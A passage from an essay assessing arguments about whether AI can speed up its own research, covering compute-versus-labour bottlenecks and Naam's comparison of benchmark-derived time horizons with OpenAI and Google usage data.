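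If compute matters so much more than labour that labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the 9% falls to about 3%, which leaves the loop almost five times too weak. So the lower end of Naam's range is plausible to someone who believes compute is a strong bottleneck. But if research effort doubled over those 16 points, the loop would be about three times too weak.

A more serious problem is that any such estimate uses a single constant for the strength of a relationship that is changing. If the loop has been getting stronger, as Cunningham and colleagues think, an average over the past understates its current strength.

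Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, also doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel would bring dramatic gains. Like Lambert's main point, this implies a limit on what extra inference compute could achieve, however cheap it became.

In November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data on AI use in practice with a curve that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the curve gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data, about 12 minutes, and 177 times the horizon in Google's, about 9 minutes. When the comparison is limited to the same models, the gaps fall to 33 and 41 times.

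Naam lists three objections to this comparison:

- The index may be the wrong measure. The 26.7 hours comes from a fitted curve, so an error in the conversion would change the gap.
- Anthropic, which hasn't published similar data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.
- Some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15% of them were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach an 80% success rate, and if more than 20% were, no model could reach it.

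Naam presents evidence that real horizons are also growing more slowly than forecast, but it covers only June to October, which is too short to establish a growth rate. The gap is still large enough to suggest that test results overstate how much research AI can do alone. If so, reliable labour is in short supply, and more chips would help only if they helped companies build more reliable models.
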